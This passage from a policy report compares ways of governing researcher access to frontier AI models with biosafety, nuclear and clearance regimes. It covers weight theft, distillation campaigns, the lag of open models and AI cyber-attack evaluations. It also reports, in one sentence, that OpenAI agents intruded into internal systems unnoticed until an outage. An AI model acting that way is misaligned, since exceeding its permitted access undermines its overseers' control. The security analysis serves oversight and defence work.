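A pathogen attacks bodies, which change slowly, have evolved defences and have been studied intensively. An AI system could do harm through computer networks, power grids, financial markets or politics, or could harm bodies by helping someone make a weapon. Few of these targets have defences as well tested as an immune system.

AI models can be misused in many ways, which makes a single scale of levels hard to apply. A biosafety committee can ask how a microbe spreads and how small a dose infects. But a model may be very good at breaking into computers and of little use in biology, so one overall grade would overstate one danger or understate the other. Several developers avoid this problem by setting separate thresholds for each kind of misuse. The variety matters less for containment, because running a model on a computer with no outside connection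 limits what it can reach, whatever the target.

Societies are also better prepared for disease than for AI misuse. Health services can redirect money and staff to a pandemic, laboratories have spent decades reducing accidents, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Defences against AI misuse are newer and less proven. But by the logic of biosafety, this is a reason for more caution with AI, because the lack of a vaccine or treatment is one of the criteria for placing a pathogen in BSL-4.

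Biology also has more developed standards. Doctors and laboratories know which diseases and accidents to report, and to whom. AI had almost nothing comparable until recently. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents, and the United States has the voluntary practices of October 2026.

A technician who breaks the rules in a BSL-3 laboratory may infect herself, so she has a personal reason to follow them. An AI researcher who skips a precaution is rarely in physical danger, so an AI regime would probably have to rely more on monitoring and penalties than a biosafety regime does.

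Someone who thinks these differences outweigh the similarities can still use methods from biology if they check that each one suits AI. Some critics of the nuclear comparison do this.

### How nuclear technology differs from AI

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept one important similarity. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, an advanced model requires specialised chips, and few countries have either in quantity. Otherwise they see mostly differences. Shipments of reactors, fuel and centrifuges across a border are easy to notice, while a developer that releases a model openly can do very little to stop its spread. Private companies also dominate AI. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two.

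Critics of the nuclear comparison put particular weight on the line between peaceful and military use. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, so inspectors know what to look for. AI models have no such line, because a model that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

The nuclear line is less sharp than this suggests. France, for example, extracts plutonium from used fuel to make new fuel for its power stations. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, most proliferation crises have been disputes about where the line lay. Governments worked out the thresholds through long political, legal and technical negotiation, and they adopted the instruments that states would accept, not always the most foolproof ones. Nuclear technology, like AI today, began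 without an agreed line.

Horowitz and Kahn add that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This makes any threshold for AI look arbitrary. But regulatory thresholds for nuclear material are also somewhat arbitrary, since 1.9 kg of plutonium is hardly safer than 2 kg.

Some of the earlier criticism was about international oversight, after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an agency for AI like the IAEA. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) replied that nuclear technology and AI were too different. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) argued that people understand how nuclear weapons could destroy the world, but that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could do so. Access rules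 do not depend on such a path, because AI can also do harm in ways that everyone already understands, such as when an intruder uses a model to break into a hospital's network.

The critics still favor regulation. Horowitz and Kahn would look to bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Klyman and Piliero reject the nuclear model but borrow from biosafety. They want companies to assess the risks of advanced systems in secure facilities before release. If a system could cause a massive cyberattack, they would consider holding its developers to standards like those for gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. They also suggest sorting laboratories of concern into tiers.

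### What an imperfect analogy can still do

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) argues that critics overlook several uses of the nuclear comparison. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation for lessons about AI, and found three uses that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike.

Nuclear history can supply concepts, such as the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In their version, states deter rivals from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage the rivals' AI infrastructure.

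Nuclear history can also supply warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the reviewed works concludes that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Another, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies got around the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord infers that important ideas in AI would leak even from laboratories with equally strict security.

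The third use is to widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. Governments once seriously considered handing a revolutionary weapon to an international authority, so a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as absurd.

Hatz's total of 43 works is not evidence that the comparison is sound, because she included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. An article that only attacked the comparison would not have qualified.

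Her defence does not extend to copying access rules directly, because she says that copying a policy requires a closer similarity than these three uses do. Policymakers lose little by considering a historical warning that turns out not to apply to AI, but a citizenship rule would exclude researchers as soon as it took effect, even if it protected nobody.

The works she reviewed on domestic safety regulation recommend incident reporting, outside oversight and a requirement that developers show that risks stay below a set threshold. These practices are easier to transfer to AI because they regulate developers' conduct and do not depend on a scarce material.

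*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, uses the missing conditions to test which model of governance suits AI. AI may suit a nuclear-style regime if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor and control. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, the governance of genetic engineering is a better model. If it poses minimal risks, something like the governance of the internet may be enough.

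A frontier model can meet Vermeer's nuclear conditions during training and fail them afterwards. Training takes a large data centre, which an inspector could visit, but someone who obtains the weights needs far less equipment to run them. Vermeer also finds that controls on non-physical assets, such as classifying information, are often necessary but not sufficient, and that effective regimes tend to concentrate on physical assets.

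### Grading the experiment

Rules for AI access could borrow the category of "dual-use research of concern" from American biosecurity policy, which covers legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. A well-known example is the work that enabled H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between mammals. Scientists argued over whether the public health benefit justified creating such a virus.

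*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposes using this category for AI. It adapts a US advisory board's list of seven kinds of biological experiment that raise concern to language models. For instance, it replaces experiments that make a vaccine less effective with the way language models outpace watermarks, fact-checking software and other defences against machine-made content.

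The new version is much less precise. Few biologists try to defeat a vaccine, so the original category covers few experiments, but almost any improvement to a language model could make its writing harder to detect. Grinbaum and Adomaitis would classify all research on powerful generative AI as research of concern, which would do little to help a review board tell risky experiments from routine ones. A shorter list might work better, and could include attempts to restore dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried to remove from a model.

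### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues grade the access itself as black-box, grey-box or white-box. They also developed a table of threats, called the Access–Risk Matrix, through three online workshops between October and December 2025 with evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, policy experts and staff from AI developers. The matrix applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer withholds, and only to outside evaluation companies and independent researchers.

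The matrix has seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights, or uses distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs to reproduce its abilities.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by adding a hidden backdoor.
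- **Safety bypass:** someone tricks the unaltered model into ignoring its safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone releases sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals or misuses an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an account stays open after the project ends.

An eighth column covers weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm. Hurel and colleagues treat this as an outcome of the other threats. They count six types of access in their summary and seven in their main text, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data.

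| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
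| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

"High" means this type of access is a main route to the threat, and an attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps significantly, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. A dash means the matrix gives no rating.

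The ratings are based on published research, reported incidents and the judgement of the experts consulted. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and many of the incidents they cite did not involve outside evaluators. They also say that queries and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, but in their table each has a high rating, while configuration has none.

For each type of risk except model manipulation, they list technical, procedural and contractual controls. To guard against theft, for example, a developer could restrict evaluators to an environment that blocks data exports, log their sessions, and require them to destroy any data they keep. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls and shares responsibility with the evaluator for the contractual controls and most of the procedural ones.

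Besides need-to-know approval, the list includes other controls used to protect state secrets, such as screening personnel, dividing the system into compartments, and requiring incidents to be reported. One control would give evaluators different tiers of access "depending on clearance or scope of evaluation", though Hurel and colleagues do not specify who would grant the clearance.

They leave out much of what gives a security clearance its force. No government investigates the applicant or makes a finding that other organisations can rely on. They have no citizenship rule, and no official assigns the model a level based on the damage a leak could do. The main sanctions are contractual and may be hard to enforce against someone in another country. A clearance system also denies access by default to anyone who has not qualified, whereas Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns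 should not impede evaluations critical to safety.

### One request under three rules

Suppose an American AI developer has trained a frontier model to remove its knowledge of how to grow dangerous viruses. A doctoral student in Brazil writes to the developer, wanting to find out whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

She asks to fine-tune the model on a small set of related texts. If its skill returns after a few examples, the earlier training probably suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. She also asks to read the model's activations, which might show traces of the knowledge even when the model fails to answer. Her results could help developers remove knowledge more thoroughly, but if the fine-tuning restores the skill, she will have a model that can help someone grow a dangerous virus.

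**A biosafety-style rule** would probably allow the study under containment. The student's supervisor and a university safety committee would assess what the model might do if its knowledge returned, as well as her planned procedures, her training and where she would work. They might let her read activations with modest precautions but require isolated computers for the fine-tuning. Her nationality would not matter, and nobody would check whether she had a motive to misuse the results.

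The committee would have trouble judging the hazard because nobody yet knows how much of the knowledge would return, though it could assume the worst and choose stricter precautions. But its approval would not oblige the developer to provide the model, because biosafety levels govern how people do the work and give nobody a right to the material.

**A clearance-style rule** would almost certainly refuse her. Officials would first check whether she was a US citizen and whether an American agency or contractor was sponsoring her. She would fail both tests, and only a rare exception for limited access could help her. They could refuse her without looking at the experiment. An American student with the same plan could get further, but she would still need a sponsor, a background investigation and a task that required this particular model. An official would also have to decide how secret the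 model was before anyone knew which level of clearance to ask for.

The Access–Risk Matrix would give the developer a list of threats to control, rather than a yes or a no. The developer would first split the request into fine-tuning and reading activations. Fine-tuning counts as changing the model's internals, which is rated high for manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation and persistence. Reading activations counts as reading its internals, which is rated high for theft and accidental exposure. The developer would then look for controls that deal with each threat.

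Some of these ratings are probably too high for what the student wants. The row on reading internals covers both weights and activations, and its high rating for theft reflects the danger that someone will copy the weights. Hosted access would let her read selected activations without receiving the weights. Manipulation is most dangerous when an altered model reaches other users, so the developer could give her a private copy and delete it afterwards. An account that expired automatically would deal with most of the persistence risk.

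Weaponisation is harder to control. If the model's knowledge returned, the student could ask it dangerous questions and write down the answers, even on an isolated computer. The developer could vet her and log her sessions. It could also run the virus questions itself and send her only the scores, so that she would learn whether the knowledge had returned without seeing the answers.

Hurel and colleagues leave the final decision to the developer and do not say how high a rating must be to justify a refusal. The matrix has no place to record how dangerous the model is, or what safety research would lose if the study did not go ahead. One developer could see four high ratings for fine-tuning and reject the student, while another could use the same matrix and accept her with a private copy, an expiry date and scores instead of answers.

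## Model weights can be copied without anything going missing

The Brazilian student's private copy, expiry date and scores would protect the developer only if the weights stayed on the developer's machines. If she or anyone else obtained the weights, the developer could no longer end that person's access, log their sessions or filter their questions. It might not know that the weights had been copied, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

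### Inventory, recall and revocation

If an employee copies a model's weights onto an outside computer, the original files remain in place and unchanged, so an inventory won't reveal the theft. Only the copying itself leaves traces, such as an entry in an access log or a surge in outgoing traffic, and the developer has to be watching for them. A thief with administrator privileges may be able to erase the log.

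Even if the developer discovers the theft, it can't recall the weights without finding every copy, and each holder can easily make more. A cooperative holder still can't prove that he has deleted his last copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the same "copy problem" with published research, where removing a paper from its website does nothing to the copies people have already downloaded.

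Revoking access fails too, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without an account or any contact with the developer. The developer can cancel the licence, but that only helps if a court can enforce the cancellation against the user. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. By contrast, a laboratory that loses its select agent registration has to give up its stock, and an inspector can check the freezers to confirm that it has.

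RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the files online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Mistral had watermarked that copy, which can help trace a leak but can't undo it. In both cases the weights apparently leaked through someone the developer had trusted with them.

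### How long it takes to copy a model

The time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

copying time = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits per second

A parameter is one of the numbers in the weights. If a model has a trillion parameters and stores each one in 16 bits, the file contains 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Transferring it over a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take about 4.4 hours. A thief could first compress the weights to 4 bits per parameter, usually with some loss of quality, which would reduce the file to half a terabyte and the transfer to about 1.1 hours.

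The table also covers a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size Forkast (2026) gives for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The last column shows how many chips with 80 gigabytes of memory are needed just to hold the weights.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | File size | Copying time at 1 gigabit per second | 80-gigabyte chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
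| 1 trillion | 16 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 25 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 7 |
| 2.8 trillion | 16 | 5.6 TB | 12.4 hours | 70 |
| 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 18 |

The size of the file gives the developer some protection. RAND expects large weights to make theft easier to monitor or prevent, whereas an engineer could memorize a model's architecture. A developer could also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 1 megabit per second, the 2-terabyte file would take about 185 days to transfer. But that limit would not stop someone who could copy the file to a portable drive and carry it out.

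### What it takes to run the copy

The stolen file does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware. To answer at a useful speed, a large model normally has to fit in the memory of accelerators, chips built for AI calculations. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator in data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 2-terabyte file needs at least 25 H100s. The half-terabyte version needs seven, plus some spare memory to work in, so it could barely fit on a standard server with eight.

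This is far less hardware than developers use for training. Sastry and colleagues cite a cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts, and such a site is hard to hide. At the same power per chip, an eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts. A thief who doesn't own a server can rent one from a cloud company.

Running a model also costs far less than training it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At that price, processing a million words would cost less than $7.

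The hardware requirement therefore keeps out a casual thief but not a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group. This barrier also weakens over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards caught up with frontier models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

### Nuclear material

Copying weakens the comparison with nuclear accounting the most. If a developer tracked its weights the way a plant tracks its plutonium, it would start the month with one file, record no shipments, find one file at the end and conclude that nothing was missing, even if a thief had made a hundred copies. More precise measurements would not help, because copying leaves no shortfall to measure.

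Guards, fences and access controls can keep a thief away from the weights. If those barriers fail at a nuclear plant, the plant can still discover the theft when it accounts for its material and finds some missing. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so an AI developer would have to catch the thief during the few hours of copying or soon afterwards from its logs.

Knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon can also be copied, but Sastry and colleagues point out that it has often not been enough to produce a bomb, because the builder still needs fissile material. They find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, which someone with moderate machine learning skills could use without paying for the computing power that went into training.

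### Pathogens

Copying is a weaker objection to the comparison with pathogens. A thief can grow more bacteria from a tiny amount of a culture, and the laboratory, which can also grow more, may never notice the loss. This is partly why the select agent rules don't require inventory records for working stock. Biosafety levels aim to keep an organism inside a room, on the assumption that it will multiply if it gets out, and they don't depend on counting.

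Researchers can also recreate some viruses without a sample. In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer reported making infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using the virus's published genetic sequence. In 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported doing the same for horsepox, whose genome is more than 25 times as long. This worried biosecurity experts because horsepox is related to smallpox, and governments had relied on confining the last known smallpox stocks to two laboratories.

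Regulators continued to control pathogens after these experiments. The US select agent rules also cover genetic material that can produce infectious forms of the listed viruses, and many companies that make DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. They also warn that AI can help design sequences different enough from known ones to pass the checks.

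For a model, the equivalent step is to load the weights onto chips, which requires much less skill. Chan and colleagues conclude from laboratory studies that hands-on experience remains a substantial barrier in biology. In one trial with 153 participants, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus, although a later analysis argues that such studies understate the risk. Biology therefore shows that a regime can keep working despite copying, but in biology a difficult physical step remained after the copying.

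### State secrets

The objection that weights can be copied is weakest against the comparison with security clearances, because a photographed document is as useful to a foreign government as the original. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied a large number of classified files and left the originals in place. US officials later said they might never know everything he had taken.

Governments therefore built their secrecy systems around the people who can see information. They vet these people, show them only what they need for their work, record what they access and prosecute leaks. A developer could take most of these measures to protect its weights, but it would need the government to prosecute leaks and to carry out the more intrusive investigations.

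Weights are easier to protect than secrets in one respect. An analyst has to read a secret report to use it, but a customer can use a model without seeing its weights. RAND notes that people use model weights constantly, but most uses don't require unrestricted read access to the whole file. A developer can therefore let many people use a model while allowing only a few employees, or none, to copy the weights.

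Attempts to keep ideas secret have a poor record when other people can work them out or publish them. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, which Sastry and colleagues cite as a warning about controlling AI algorithms. Leaked documents stay classified even after a newspaper publishes them, so a government can still punish officials who handle them carelessly. But RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public.

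### Hosted access and RAND's security levels

A good reply to the copying objection from defenders of graded access is that most researchers don't need the weights. Hosted access is enough for them, even for fine-tuning or reading activations, and the developer can withdraw it, as a laboratory can take back a key.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that certain kinds of safety research require access to model weights, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work. An access regime could treat these projects separately and require researchers to work in a secure room or on the developer's premises.

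Hosted access also leaves the weights only as safe as the host. RAND proposed five security levels for weights, each defined by the kind of attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- **Level 3:** organised cybercrime groups and the developer's own staff.
- **Level 4:** routine operations by leading state hacking agencies.
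- **Level 5:** the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

The levels are based partly on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. As with biosafety levels, each one adds precautions to the one below, but the threat is an intelligent opponent instead of a microbe. RAND concluded in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would require far more investment than developers seemed likely to make.

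Developers have set modest targets on this scale. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended roughly level 2 for models that reached its misuse thresholds. Anthropic's ASL-3 rules, as it first applied them in May 2025, were meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not a state that specifically targeted the company.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether developers meet even these targets, since security teams have good reasons to keep their defences private. The 2026 accidents are not encouraging, since OpenAI learned of its agents' intrusion into internal systems only from an outage. A developer that overlooks its own agents might also overlook a skilled intruder, though the incident doesn't prove that the agents could have taken the weights.

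For a rule on research access, the developer's security therefore matters more than the researcher's nationality or qualifications. Refusing the Brazilian student would not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the company.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even if the weights file is perfectly secure, someone can still distill the model by training another model on its answers. Developers use distillation legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can do the same with a hosted model if it can ask enough questions.

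In February 2026, Anthropic announced in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax generated over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). The companies concentrated on Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools.

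The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. The companies bought access through resellers that mixed the companies' requests with ordinary traffic and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic already barred use of its services in China, and the companies evaded that ban as well as the account closures.

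ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba. That is about nine times the February total. The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Their joint notice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' AI strategy.

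These accusations come from competitors and a rival government, and they include counts of the questions asked, not measurements of the abilities the companies gained. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but could not quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that the disclosures do not measure how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation.

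Distillation copies a model less faithfully than theft does. The new model learns mainly from the original's answers to the questions its developer asked, so it may miss abilities that the original's refusals concealed. It may also lack the original's safeguards, because its developer doesn't have to train them in.

Access tiers that range from black-box to white-box protect poorly against distillation, which needs only black-box access. Limiting query volume and checking who is behind an account would do more. These measures need not burden most academic work, because a study that sends a model several thousand queries looks very different from a distillation campaign that sends millions.

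### How soon open models catch up

A developer could prevent both theft and distillation and still lose control of a capability, because another developer might develop it independently and publish the weights. The value of a restriction therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had put the lag at around three months, so there is no clear sign that the lag is shrinking overall.

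AISI measured the lag for hacking skills alone and found it was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network, where an attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

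AISI warns that these results may not predict how quickly open models will match the large advances that two closed models made in April 2026. The evidence since then is mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the newest closed models. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, lagged by six to seven months in hacking skills.

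The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking supports the allegations that Moonshot distilled Claude. That would make sense if Claude refused many hacking questions, leaving anyone distilling it with less to learn from, but the test results can't establish that Moonshot did so.

The general lag may also be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's estimate, open models would trail by seven or eight months. It also cautions that some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

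### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. This is a reason to give security researchers access quickly. If vetting took six months, an open model of similar ability might appear before a researcher could start work.

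The delay also repeats, because by the time an open model matches the best closed models of a few months earlier, closed developers have usually built better ones. Restricting access to their newest models can therefore keep defenders permanently a few months ahead. That helps in cybersecurity, where much depends on whether the defender or the attacker finds a flaw first.

Restricting access helps less with a danger that has a fixed threshold. Suppose a model became good enough to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Once an equally capable open model existed, the novice could use that instead, even if closed models had improved further. The restriction would only have delayed the danger, and the value of the delay would depend on whether governments used the time to improve vaccines, disease surveillance and the screening of DNA orders. Few of those improvements can be ready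 in four months.

Open models that trail the frontier by half a year can also be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It succeeded for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

A government can keep a secret for decades if no one leaks it and no rival discovers the same thing. Uranium enrichment remains difficult even though the science is old. Access rules for AI models stay useful for less time, so they would need to expire or move to newer models as open models caught up. Otherwise they would restrict researchers who use a closed model while anyone could download an equally capable open one.

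### Counting chips instead

Because weights are hard to track, some researchers would track chips instead. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect. A chip's owner can stop other people from using it, and two users can't use the same computing power at the same time. Chips can be counted and their performance measured. Finally, very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

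Nuclear accounting works much better for chips than for weights. If a data centre should have 20,000 accelerators and an inspector finds 19,900, a hundred are missing. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry that would give each chip a unique identifier, with inspections to confirm its location. They compare training a model to enriching uranium, because both turn a scarce input into something more dangerous through a long and expensive process. A chip is more like a centrifuge than the uranium, since it does the processing and remains afterwards.

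Controls on data-centre AI chips could place little burden on ordinary computer users. By one estimate, these chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Controlling chips has disadvantages too. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they might uranium, and smugglers have already moved large numbers into China. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre doesn't know which models they are running. Finding out would require the owner to monitor customers' work, which would reduce their privacy. Developers also keep learning to get the same performance from less hardware.

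The main weakness of counting chips is that it controls training much better than copying. Regulators could use a registry to spot someone assembling 20,000 accelerators to build a frontier model, but they would have much more trouble spotting a thief who already had the weights and needed only one eight-chip server. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the release of weights threatens any regime based on computing power, and call for strong cybersecurity alongside such controls.

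They also recommend reviewing the thresholds for controlled chips at least once a year. They cite the select agent program, which must review its list of pathogens every two years, as a possible model. At the pace Epoch measured, open models would catch up with the closed frontier about six times in two years.

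## A model's danger is often unknown until someone tests for it

If access rules have to move to newer models every few months, someone has to grade each new model soon after it appears. Under graded access, the grade determines who may study the model and how deeply. But testers often need deep access to find the right grade, because a dangerous ability may not show up in the public version. A strict rule could therefore keep out the people most likely to discover that the grade was wrong.

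In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels for outside evaluators. They suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk, and that white-box access might suit a model whose capabilities have jumped. This is circular, because evaluators may need white-box tools to learn that a supposedly minor update made capabilities jump. They would also consider white-box access when a release decision depends on the evaluation, which avoids the circularity because a developer knows that before testing starts.

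Developers can also avoid this circularity themselves, because their own staff have full access from the beginning. Staff can test the model, assign it a first grade, and use that grade to decide which outsiders get access. Everyone else then relies on those first tests, so it matters how often such tests miss a danger.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

A successful test shows that a model has an ability, such as breaking into the test network. A failed test shows only that one version of the model didn't succeed with particular prompts, tools and computing power. Better ways of drawing out the model's abilities often raise the score.

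Computing power is the best-measured example. An agent produces tokens as it works, and testers usually cap how many it may use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes raising this cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Agents then solved about 8% of the hacking tasks that they had never solved under the lower cap. An attempt with the higher cap cost about $10 on average, which almost any attacker could afford.

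The cap also changes estimates of the longest tasks a model can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. With 80% reliability, the best models could complete hacking tasks of about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. But more computing power didn't help on a set of health questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

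Further training can reveal even more about what a model can do, as the Brazilian student hoped when she asked to fine-tune one. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to fine-tune models because, they say, it gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how quickly a result can go out of date. AISI ran them on the same 32-step corporate network it later used to test open models, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

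No model that AISI has tested finished this network with a budget below 30 million tokens. A team that stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded no successes and might have concluded that the models couldn't finish the network.

Mythos Preview failed on a second network, which simulated an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck on the office computers and never properly reached the industrial equipment. AISI then received a version of the same model from later in its development. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

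With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. Completing the industrial network is better evidence of a real improvement, since no model had done it before. A regulator who had graded Mythos Preview on the first results would have had to reconsider the grade, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

These tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. But more computing power would probably have raised the scores. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two networks, compared seven earlier models and found that performance didn't level off at any computing budget tested.

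### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

More access doesn't guarantee a usable measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time.

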